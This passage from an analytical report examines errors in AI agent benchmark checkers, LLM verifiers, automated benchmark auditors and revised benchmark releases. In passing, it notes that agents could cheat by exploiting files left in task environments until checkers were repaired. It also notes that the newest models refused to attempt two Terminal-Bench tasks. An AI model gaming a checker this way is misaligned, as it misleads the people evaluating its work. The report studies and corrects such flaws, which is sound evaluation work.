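False fails did not affect all agents equally. On WebArena, the experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses their order. The order could not have changed if the rules had the same error rates for both agents, as the formula in the first section assumes. The reversal is small, though, since each agent attempted 78 tasks and Qwen2.5-VL led by only three under the rules.

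### Mistakes by the second judges

For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert re-examine 30 of the episodes that Lù's team had labelled as successes. The expert judged 8 (27%) to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 episodes, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. Some of the disagreement may also come from the new expert's guidelines rather than oversights.

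Errors on this scale would make it much less certain how often the rule-based checkers reject good attempts, though they would still reject many. Suppose 27% of the 295 successes, about 79, were really failures. If the checkers had rejected all 79, only 51 of their 130 apparent false fails would be real, and their recall would be 76% instead of 55.9%. If the mislabelled episodes were spread evenly, recall would stay the same but precision would fall from 83.8% to about 61%.

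Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of success criteria from the task description alone. An earlier version wrote and scored the criteria in one step, and tended to produce criteria that fit what the agent had done. The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and scores the criterion using only the most relevant ones, so that the model isn't given more images than it can use well. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. A further step checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

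The verifier gives two results, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that is blocked by a CAPTCHA and reports it clearly can earn full marks on the first and fail the second. With a single verdict, that episode would count the same as one in which the agent chose the wrong product.

On 140 episodes labelled by in-house experts, the verifier accepted only 1% of the failed attempts. The judge supplied with the WebVoyager benchmark accepted 45%, and WebJudge accepted 22%. But the verifier rejected 32% of the successful attempts, so it is much more reliable when it passes an episode than when it fails one.

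Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 106 episodes labelled by outside annotators, kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.53 to 0.57 among the annotators.

However, the 0.58 is based on labels the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa was only 0.39 against the labels they had given beforehand, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves. Raw agreement was almost the same, at 79% and 80%. The verifier's kappa was lower because it marked most episodes as failures, and a judge that does this will often agree with people by chance, which kappa corrects for. The conclusion therefore holds for raw agreement, but on kappa it depends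 on labels that the verifier had influenced.

Annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success after reading the verifier's reasons, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Some of these corrected real mistakes. One annotator had accepted an episode in which the agent was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to show them some wrong explanations.

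A second judge's errors can be mistaken for the checker's. Microsoft's Fara-7B agent scored 39.6% on WebTailBench according to the benchmark's checker but 23.2% according to the Universal Verifier. If the verifier were always right, the checker's score would be 16 points too high. But on the 140 episodes above, which came from the same agent and benchmark, the verifier accepted 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. With these rates, the formula from the first section gives a true success rate of about 33%, so the verifier's errors would account for more than half of the 16-point gap.

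### Correct code and code fit to merge

For coding tasks, the second judges can be the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it makes it part of the project. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and they chose a main reason for each rejection:

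- The patch does not fix the issue or has bugs.
- It breaks other code.
- Its quality is too low, for example because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

In the first two cases, a patch that passed the tests is a false pass. In the third, the patch may do exactly what the issue asked, in which case the pass is correct even though the project would not want the patch in that form.

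Maintainers can also disagree about what counts as good code, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

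The 24-point gap includes rejections for quality as well as false passes. This helps explain why it is much larger than Wang, Pradel and Liu's results would suggest. Their estimates imply that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

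The right standard depends on the use. A company estimating how much review its programmers will still have to do should look at whether patches would be merged. A researcher who uses the tests to decide whether an overseer correctly judged a repair needs to know whether the code works. If that overseer rejects a working patch because it is badly written, the overseer's verdict and the test result measure different things, and both may be correct.

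METR also had maintainers review 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one task. This suggests that false fails are uncommon on SWE-bench Verified, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and 27 tasks are too few to rule out a substantial rate.

Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, found many more false fails in SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times. An LLM judge decided whether each patch solved the problem, a narrower question than whether a maintainer would merge it. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

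If these are shares of the wrong and the correct solutions, an agent that really solves 60% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks would score about 49%. A true 10-point lead over another agent would shrink to less than 7 points. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark also found that weak tests were less common than other faults, which supports the direction of Datacurve's result.

The exact rates are less certain. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison, and with 30 tasks a single unfair test could account for up to 30 false fails. The judge's errors also affect every figure. The near-perfect agreement on DeepSWE shows that the judge is not error-prone on code in general, but it may still make more mistakes on SWE-bench Pro.

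The judge put DeepSWE's rate of false passes at 0.3%, but in the *Veritas* experiment, shortened solutions got full marks on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks. Agents may rarely leave out the pieces that the tests fail to check. Or the judge may overlook the same omissions as the tests, in which case the true rate of false passes is higher than 0.3%. Programmers could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of the passing patches.

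## AI agents as auditors of benchmarks

OpenAI used 93 developers for its first screening of SWE-bench. Several groups have since used language models to search whole benchmarks for defects, and two of the resulting tools cost less than a dollar per task to run. As in OpenAI's agent-assisted review of SWE-bench Pro, the models flag possible defects and people decide which are real. The models make many plausible complaints, so the quality of an audit depends on how well its findings are checked.

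### Comparing the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a model each task's instruction, reference solution, checker code and environment setup. In a single call, the model works through each part, looks for inconsistencies between them, and cites the lines that support each finding.

Tu and colleagues first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. One task asks for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the checker looks for names such as "Foscarnet", so it fails an agent that follows the instruction. Another task's instruction names the wrong data file. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had missed both defects in review. The creators later confirmed all 12 defects that the team reported, which shows that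 BenchGuard finds real defects. The confirmations don't show what share of the benchmark's defects it finds, because they cover only those the audit reported.

BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, offers a more independent test. Experts had already re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and the team split those revisions into 24 issues. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 13 of them exactly (54%). Together the five models found 20 (83%).

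Pooling the models also gave people more findings to review. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, and 272 of these did not match any expert revision, even partly. Tu and colleagues read all 272 in under an hour and considered 24 to be strong signs of a real contradiction, which came to five distinct problems after duplicates were removed. In one, the reference solution drops two samples that the agent is never instructed to drop. All five models reported this problem, but the experts had not. Most of the other 248 findings were general complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for details that the agent would already have.

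Twenty-one of the experts' 24 issues concerned incomplete instructions. In one task, the reference solution adjusts for patients' sex, but the instruction doesn't mention this. A checker based on that solution will reject a reasonable analysis that omits the adjustment, so such gaps mainly cause false fails.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that uses AI agents that can open files and run commands. One agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's instruction, tests and solution are. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then reads these files and reports problems with the instruction, the environment or the evaluation.

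The auditor's instructions ask it to imagine giving only the task description to five competent developers. If most of them could reliably write a solution that the tests accept, the task is sound. A *minor* issue is a gap that a developer could close with some deliberate work. A *major* issue is a gap that no expertise would overcome, or a test that checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, for example, the agent must set up a simulated Windows 3.11 computer so that other programs can send it key presses. Several standard methods would work, but the test accepts only a connection at one file path, which the task description doesn't give.

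The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks without seeing any trajectories. It reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks | With a major issue | With only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
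| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

Mathematics tasks usually ask for a number, which a simple program can compare with the stored answer. Safety tasks more often rely on LLM judges and rubrics, and about half of the issues in that field concerned the evaluation. Most of the 168 benchmarks don't test agents. The combined rate for coding and agents, the two fields closest to this report's subject, is 16.7%.

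The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks in the same field. Four of the 22 safety benchmarks account for just over half of the safety tasks with major issues. The auditor flagged 197 of 200 tasks in BenchmarkCards, one of those four, but 8 of 110 in OS-Harm. When the auditor flags nearly every task, the likely cause is a single problem, such as a fault in shared grading code or a misunderstanding by the auditor.

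On SWE-bench Pro, the auditor's results are close to OpenAI's only if minor issues count. The auditor reported major issues in 12% of tasks and only minor ones in another 19%, while OpenAI's two reviews judged 27% and 34% of the same tasks broken. On SWE-bench Verified, the auditor flagged 57 of the 500 tasks for major or minor issues, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found among just 138, so reading the files alone probably misses many defects.

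### How often the auditor is right

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs to 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues identified 21 issues in those repairs, of which their auditor had found 14 (67%), or 17 counting partial matches. The issues it missed included a test that rejected software built with a valid alternative tool, and leftover files that let an agent cheat. For this comparison the auditor ran on Opus 4.6 and could read trajectories, so 67% is not the detection rate of the larger audit.

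To check whether reported issues were real, the team reviewed 56 major ones from the audit without trajectories. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. They also fully agreed with 92% of 25 major issues that the auditor had found in SWE-bench Verified using trajectories. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals for full agreement are roughly 60% to 83% and 75% to 98%, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The 56 issues came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none in the medical or safety groups. The 42.2% figure for safety therefore relies on the model's reading, which the team did not check against a sample from that group.

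If 73% of the tasks with a reported major issue really have one, and the auditor finds 67% of all tasks that do, the true share of tasks with a major issue is roughly 25.7% × 0.73 ÷ 0.67, or 28%. This is close to the reported 25.7% only because the false alarms and missed defects nearly cancel out, which they may not do in other fields.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also audited eight benchmarks both with and without trajectories. On average, the audit without trajectories gave a major rating to 53% of the major issues found with them. The team takes this overlap as support for the cheaper method, but that method missed or downgraded the rest. Some of those issues can only be seen in a trajectory, such as a change in the environment since the task was written. Others may have been missed or downgraded because the model doesn't always reach the same conclusion, and repeating the same audit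 would show how often that happens.

Trajectories could also make an auditor too ready to excuse agents, but the team found that it flagged many tasks that agents had passed.

The people who check the auditor's findings also make judgments. In one task from the benchmark Toolathlon, the agent must list sources for 20 AI models and prefer official ones. For one model, the auditor found that the checker accepted only a link to a private person's copy. The auditor called this a major issue, but the human reviewer disagreed. Submitting an official link would at least show whether the checker accepts it.

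### Running the counterexamples

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Agents' Last Exam. A model read about 43,000 lines of checker code for 82 tasks and listed suspected defects. The team then filtered the list in several steps.

| Step | Findings remaining |
|---|---|
| The auditor suspects a defect | 723 |
| The code it cites exists | 715 |
| A second model cannot refute the finding | 158 |
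| The team runs a counterexample | 70 |
| The counterexample scores as the auditor predicted | 36 |

The second model saw only the finding and the code, and had to reject anything it doubted. 83% of its rejections were on the grounds that the behaviour was intended or the problem exaggerated, and only 4% were on the grounds that the first model had misread the code or invented numbers. The first model was therefore usually right about what the code does, and the disagreement was about what the task requires. This strict filter probably also removed some real defects.

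Of the 70 counterexamples, 38 gave a clear result, and 36 of those confirmed the finding. The other 2 did not score as predicted. One more failed to run, and the remaining 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks on the team's systems. If the reference solution scores 60%, for example, a score of 60% for a faulty answer gives little indication of whether the checker detected the fault.

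The 36 confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 tasks (33%). The count rises to 62 tasks (76%) if it includes findings that passed the second model's review but that nobody tested by running them. The high confirmation rate suggests that many of the extra 35 tasks are also defective, although tasks with a working reference solution may not be typical of the rest.

In 91 of the 158 surviving findings, the checker was too lenient, and in 29 it was too strict. In one task, the agent has to process transactions and match them to customers. The checker checks five totals but not the matches themselves, so it gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

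This is the opposite of the BixBench result, where most issues were vague task instructions. The two audits covered different benchmarks and also gave their auditors different instructions. Auto Benchmark Audit's rules do mention tests that accept wrong work, but the main question is whether competent developers would pass. Competent developers would pass the transaction task, so that question doesn't expose the defect. The auditor in *Veritas* instead looked for the exact conditions in the code that separate a pass from a fail, then wrote some attempts that met them and some that didn't.

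### Proofs that a task is impossible

An auditor who calls a task impossible may have missed a solution. The benchmark in *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent support such a claim with a mathematical proof.

The benchmark contains 43 software projects. For each, the agent must prove that a program meets a set of *specifications*, which are precise statements of what the program has to do. In one version of the task, it also writes the program. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies every step. If the agent believes that a specification *S* is faulty, it can instead submit a proof that

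there is no program *f* for which *S*(*f*) is true.

An AI agent can prove that several specifications contradict one another even though each can be met alone. When the benchmark supplies the program, the agent can also prove that the program violates the specifications.

One project includes a function for reading Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required the function to recognise "=" as padding, and another required it to reject every character with a numerical code between those of "9" (57) and "A" (65). The code for "=" is 61, so no function can satisfy both. GPT-5.5 proved the contradiction, which human reviewers had missed, and Ye and colleagues exempted "=" from the second specification.

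A proof of this kind covers every possible program, and its validity doesn't depend on the agent's reliability because Lean checks it. Running a counterexample shows only how the checker handles one attempt.

During development, the mechanism exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, 16 of them in a single project. For 34 of the 38, the agent's own proof was enough to expose the fault. Ye and colleagues repaired all 38 before running the published evaluation.

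The method works only where the requirements are written formally, and most agent benchmarks state them in ordinary language. It also can't show that a specification matches what the designer wanted. A specification that requires too little is easy to meet, so there is no contradiction to prove, and a program that does the wrong thing may still pass. Ye and colleagues rely on human review to find such gaps. Repairs need review too. Their first attempt to fix four specifications about counting bits was wrong, and a second auditor caught the mistake.

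### Blind spots that auditors share with agents

The models that audit benchmarks are often the ones the benchmarks rank, or close relatives of them. Suppose a task's only instruction is "sort the records", but the tests require the largest first. If Claude models tend to sort that way, a Claude auditor may not notice the ambiguity. Claude agents will pass, while equally capable agents that put the smallest first will fail. The audit would leave in place a task that favours the auditor's own family. An auditor could overlook an LLM judge's mistakes for the same reason.

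The BenchGuard results show that different models miss different defects. On BixBench, only GPT-5.4 reported LLM judges tied to one way of solving a task. On ScienceAgentBench, only Opus 4.6 found a defect involving contaminated test data, even when the models could also see agents' programs. Auditors from several companies are therefore likely to find more defects than a single auditor would.

Different AI agents may still miss the same defects. When two agents audited Vero during its development, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 faulty specifications and OpenAI's Codex found 30. They had 25 in common, so together they found 38. If each agent's chance of finding a defect did not depend on whether the other had found it, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 ÷ 25, or about 40, leaving two undiscovered. But if some defects are hard for both agents to find, the true total is higher, and the overlap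 would not show this.

Shared judgment can also affect an auditor's score when a model grades the findings. Tu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the five auditors, to decide which BenchGuard findings matched the experts' issues. Gemini counted 20 exact matches out of 24, while two other models counted 19 and 17. The team checked the 20 by hand and found no mistakes, so the counts may differ only because some models defined a match more strictly.

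An executed counterexample doesn't depend on the auditor's opinion of the checker, which is the best reply to the objection that using AI agents to audit agent benchmarks is circular. For example, one checker in Agents' Last Exam passes a medical survival analysis in which random numbers replace the survival times, and this is a defect no matter which model suggested the test.

Even when a checker gives the predicted verdict, someone still has to decide whether the attempt is wrong, which is not always obvious. In the audit of simulated robots, the image review rejected about two-thirds of the situations in which the checker had given that verdict. Execution can remove false alarms, but it can't reveal defects that no auditor suspected.

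Planting known faults in a checker is one way to measure what an auditor misses. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave their auditor one correct checker and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported nothing in the first and found the defect in the second, but one planted defect is far too few to estimate how many defects it would miss.

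## Revised releases and whether old and new scores can be compared

The makers of several audited benchmarks have since published repaired versions. These releases fix known faults, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If an agent scored 60% on the old version and a later agent scores 70% on the new one, the ten-point difference may come from a better agent, a fairer checker or an easier set of tasks.

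Many of these releases have "Verified" in their name, but the word can mean different things. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks selected from a much larger set, while OSWorld-Verified keeps all 369 original tasks and repairs many of them. The table lists the main revisions since then.

| Release | Date | Tasks before and after | What the makers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | 369, 369 | Mainly checkers, plus some instructions, websites and the machines that run the tasks |
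| WebArena Verified | December 2025 | 812, 812 | Checkers, ambiguous instructions and the format of answers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 89, 89 | Instructions, tests, outside dependencies or resource limits in 28 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | August 2026 | 74, 66 | Removed 8 tasks, repaired 19 and set new limits for all |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | September 2026 | 731, 642 | Repaired or removed faulty tasks |

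### What the new versions changed

Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, which change without notice. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That drop must be in its score on the browser tasks alone, since 13 tasks are 28% of 46 but only 3.5% of all 369 OSWorld tasks.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the lab repaired its own benchmark, OSWorld. The lab had spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release, but about ten people still spent roughly two months on more than 300 reported problems. One task asks the agent to join two data files but gives no rule for the header rows, so the new checker accepts any valid way of joining them. The lab had marked another task, changing a code editor's background, as impossible, but agents did it by installing an extension.

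The lab changed the checkers rather than the tasks wherever it could, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Most of the changes it describes make the checkers more lenient. The checkers now tolerate small differences in colour, ignore currency signs in spreadsheets and give partial credit for documents. This should reduce false fails, but it could also cause false passes. Dong and colleagues found that 10 of 57 fail verdicts on OSWorld-Verified were still wrong, but they reviewed no passes, so the number of false passes caused by the added leniency is unknown.

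In *WebArena Verified*, a team at the software company ServiceNow reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks and replaced the loose text matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a sum of money. For tasks that change something on a site, the checker now inspects the site's stored data. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* adds that the team removed the LLM judge and that the new checkers can score a run later from a recording of its network traffic. The revision reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent the team tested.

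Agents must now also give their answers in a fixed format with a status code. The new checker can't score free-text answers from old episodes unless someone converts them to this format.

Terminal-Bench has changed most often. Version 2.0 dropped some easy tasks from 1.0, according to Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark. Snorkel says it also dropped a task that downloaded a YouTube video, because YouTube's bot defences kept changing. In February 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published its own corrected copy of 2.0, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues list as an "instruction & environment fix version". The official version 2.1 followed in May, and Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* list describes it as "inspired by" Z.ai's copy.

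Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* sorts the faults in the 28 repaired tasks into three groups: outside dependencies that had changed, resource limits too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, who had used the maintainers' proposed repairs to test their automated auditor, give examples of each:

- A task relied on a protein database whose output had changed, which broke the reference solution. Another fetched a video from YouTube, the same weakness that had led the makers to drop a task from 1.0. They stored the video in the task's environment instead.
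- A task ran out of memory while installing software, so the maintainers raised its limit from 4 to 8 gigabytes.
- An instruction told the agent to write a program that takes its inputs in a fixed order, but the test supplied them as named options.

Most of these repairs make a task easier to pass, but at least one makes a task harder. In that case, the maintainers changed the checker so that agents could no longer cheat with files left over in the task's environment.

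The effect on scores varied widely between agents. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports the largest gain, 12.1 points, for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.6. The 28 repaired tasks are 31% of the benchmark, so if the agent did equally well on the other 61 tasks in both versions, its success rate on the repaired ones must have risen by about 38 points. The score of OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 changed little. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues list it at 82.2% on version 2.0, and the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists it at 83.4% on 2.1, plus or minus 2.2 points.

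Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced 74 new tasks, and version 4.0 revises that set. Its makers removed eight tasks. The newest models always solved two of them and refused to attempt two others, the solutions to another two had become public, and the last two had unresolved faults. The makers also repaired 19 other tasks and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach.

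τ-bench and SWE-bench Pro went through the same cycle of outside audit and repair, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out. Sierra Research, which maintains τ-bench, titled its 1.0.0 release of March 2026 "Voice, knowledge, task quality". Corrections seem to have arrived together with new features, which makes their separate effect harder to measure.

Removing tasks from SWE-bench Pro can change an agent's score even if the agent's work stays the same. The best score on the original 731 tasks was 80.3%, or 587 passes. Version 2 keeps 642 of those tasks. Before any effect of the repairs, the same agent's score on the remaining tasks must be between 77.6%, if it passed all 89 removed tasks, and 91.4%, if it failed them all.

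### A higher score from the same model

A revision usually changes several things at once, and the *agent program* changes too. This is the software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. A year later, the same model, using a newer agent program, scores 80% on a revised version. The table shows how much of the rise comes from each cause.

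| Change | Tasks passed | Score | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 60 of 100 | 60.0% | |
| The makers remove 10 impossible tasks | 60 of 90 | 66.7% | 6.7 |
| Repaired checkers accept 4 correct solutions they used to reject, and reject 1 wrong one they used to accept | 63 of 90 | 70.0% | 3.3 |
| Clearer instructions lead to 3 more passes | 66 of 90 | 73.3% | 3.3 |
| Longer time limits lead to 3 more passes | 69 of 90 | 76.7% | 3.3 |
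| The newer agent program leads to 3 more passes | 72 of 90 | 80.0% | 3.3 |

The model is the same throughout, so none of the 20-point gain comes from a better model. Repairing the checkers corrects verdicts on work the agent had already done, while clearer instructions and longer limits change what the agent does. The new agent program would have raised the score on the old version too.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the makers had removed the impossible tasks last, the score would first have risen to 72 of 100 and then to 72 of 90. The removal would then account for 8 points instead of 6.7, and every other step would account for less than it does now. Anyone who publishes such a split should therefore state the order of the steps.

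The agent program can affect scores more than the revision does. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports the research behind Terminal-Bench 2.1. Switching the OpenAI model from Codex to a simpler program called Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, more than twice the largest gain from the repairs. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the model had mostly been running out of time. The loss varies by model. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with Codex CLI and 78.2% with Terminus 2.

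Step limits have a similar effect on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many actions it could take.

### Scoring the same episodes with both checkers

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a checker change is to run the old and new checkers on the same episodes. The agent's behaviour is then identical, so neither its random variation nor a newer agent program can affect the difference in scores.

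Song and colleagues repaired the 61 defects that SimAudit had found in three robot benchmarks, then ran the robots again with both the old and new checkers evaluating each episode. The new checker read the simulation's state without changing it. Before using it, they confirmed that it accepted 1,233 episodes by the scripted experts and tested it on the situations that had revealed the defects.

The table shows some of the results. A *policy* is the model that controls the robot.

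| Benchmark | Policy | Score with old checker | Score with new checker | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.2% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

Scores fell on RoboCasa365, where nearly all the defects were false passes, and rose on RoboDojo, where most were false fails. The audit of the checkers' code therefore predicted the direction of the error in real episodes, but not its size. No verdicts changed for two other policies on RoboCasa365.

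The change in a score can understate how many verdicts changed, because gained and lost passes partly cancel out. Evo-1's score fell by 2.7 points, but 5.2% of its verdicts changed. About 4% of its episodes changed from pass to fail, and a little over 1% changed from fail to pass. Researchers who use individual verdicts as labels need the 5.2% figure because, if the new checker is right, each changed verdict was previously a wrong label.

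An average over tasks can hide even more. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to click a bell, but the old checker could report success while the gripper was still above it. With the new checker, LingBot-VA kept all its successes on this task, X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, and the policy π0.5 lost every success. In another task, the robot has to move a stapler onto a mat. The old checker also required a precise angle that wasn't in the instruction, and Evo-1 never succeeded under it. Under the new checker, Evo-1 succeeded in most episodes.

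The new checker also depends on its makers' judgment. Song and colleagues count a success only if the required conditions hold for one second. Requiring half a second might produce slightly different scores from the same episodes.

### When stored episodes are not enough

When a benchmark's instructions change, rescoring old episodes can't show what an agent would have done under the new ones. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to make a database query faster. The checker also requires the database file to be unchanged, which the instruction didn't mention. If the instruction had included this requirement, an agent that altered the file might have left it alone.

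This problem affects a large part of the 2.1 release. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues attributed 10 of the 21 faults behind the maintainers' proposed repairs to the instructions, 4 to the environment and 7 to the evaluation. Some mismatches between an instruction and a test can be resolved by relaxing the test, in which case stored episodes would be enough for rescoring, but rewording the instruction requires new runs.

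The same applies to time and memory limits. If the old limit stopped an agent after an hour, the recording doesn't show whether the agent would have finished in two.

A stored episode may also lack information that the new checker needs. The robot benchmarks normally end an episode as soon as the old checker registers success, so an old recording may stop while a stack of blocks is starting to fall. A checker that waits one second then has nothing to inspect. Song and colleagues avoided this by letting each robot continue after the old checker's verdict. The makers of other benchmarks would have to save more than the final verdict from the start, such as the files the agent left behind or a copy of the final database.

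The makers of Terminal-Bench have built these distinctions into their version numbers. With version 4.0, they adopted a rule based on the three parts of a number such as 4.1.2:

- A change in the first part means that old agents must run again, because the tasks, instructions, tools or resource limits have changed.
- A change in the second part means that new checkers can score the old episodes.
- A change in the third part, for example after an edit to the documentation, means that old scores still hold.

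The rule is useful, but it doesn't apply to earlier releases. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits as well as tests, so under the new rule it would have needed a new first number. A reader who applies the rule to 2.0 and 2.1 would wrongly conclude that rescoring the old episodes is enough to compare their scores.

The third category includes pinning the version of an outside dependency so that it can no longer change. If the dependency had already changed between two agents' runs, their scores came from different environments, and pinning it now doesn't make those scores comparable.

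### Common tasks, new runs and statistical links

If stored episodes are missing or unsuitable, an evaluator can limit the comparison to tasks that both versions share. In the worked example, this removes the effect of the 10 impossible tasks. The old score on the remaining 90 is 66.7%, so the rise is 13.3 points instead of 20. To remove the effects of the repairs, the evaluator must also leave out every task whose instructions, environment or checker changed.

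Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 have 61 unchanged tasks in common. Scores on those tasks allow a fair comparison between agents, but they don't estimate the score on either full version, because the repaired tasks may need different skills. The comparison also requires results for each task, and many reports publish only a total.

After the removals and repairs in Terminal-Bench 4.0, 47 of the 74 tasks kept their instructions and tests, but the new time limit applies to every task. An agent that often ran out of time on version 3.0 could score higher on these 47 tasks without being more capable.

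Rerunning the old agents on the new version avoids most of these problems, and Terminal-Bench's makers require it after a major change. Rerunning them can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in its leaderboard run on version 4.0, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. It also becomes impossible once a company withdraws an old model, unless somebody has kept a copy.

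New runs also reintroduce random variation. GPT-5.5's 1.2-point rise between versions 2.0 and 2.1 is smaller than the uncertainty of its score on 2.1 alone, so it could be chance. The 12.1-point gain of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 is much too large to be likely due to chance. To separate the effect of the revision from the effect of newer software, the evaluator also has to use the old agent program, or run both programs on both versions.

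Exam boards face a similar problem when they set a new paper every year and want the marks to mean the same thing. They often include some questions from an earlier paper and use the results on these to *link* the two. One common model gives each candidate an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

A benchmark could use its unchanged tasks in the same way to estimate an old agent's score on a new version without rerunning the agent. Suppose 60 tasks are unchanged and all have difficulty 0. The old agent passed half of them, so its estimated ability is also 0. The new version has 30 other tasks, with a difficulty of −1 estimated from newer agents' results. The model predicts that the old agent would pass about 73% of these easier tasks, so its expected score on all 90 is (30 + 22) / 90, or about 58%.

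The prediction assumes that a task is equally hard for all agents of the same ability. The SWE-bench audits give reason to doubt this, since a model that saw an unstated name in training can pass a test that an equally capable model fails. The estimates also need results from many agents, and agents built on the same model are not independent. Linking is therefore better suited to estimating approximate trends than to deciding which of two closely matched agents is ahead.

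### Effects on rankings

A revision can change every score and still leave the agents in much the same order. Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, where 1 means an identical order. Assuming no ties, agents typically moved about one and a half places. Song and colleagues' repairs didn't change the order of the robot policies on any of the three benchmarks, although they narrowed VPP's gap to the leader on RoboDojo from 5.5 points to less than one.

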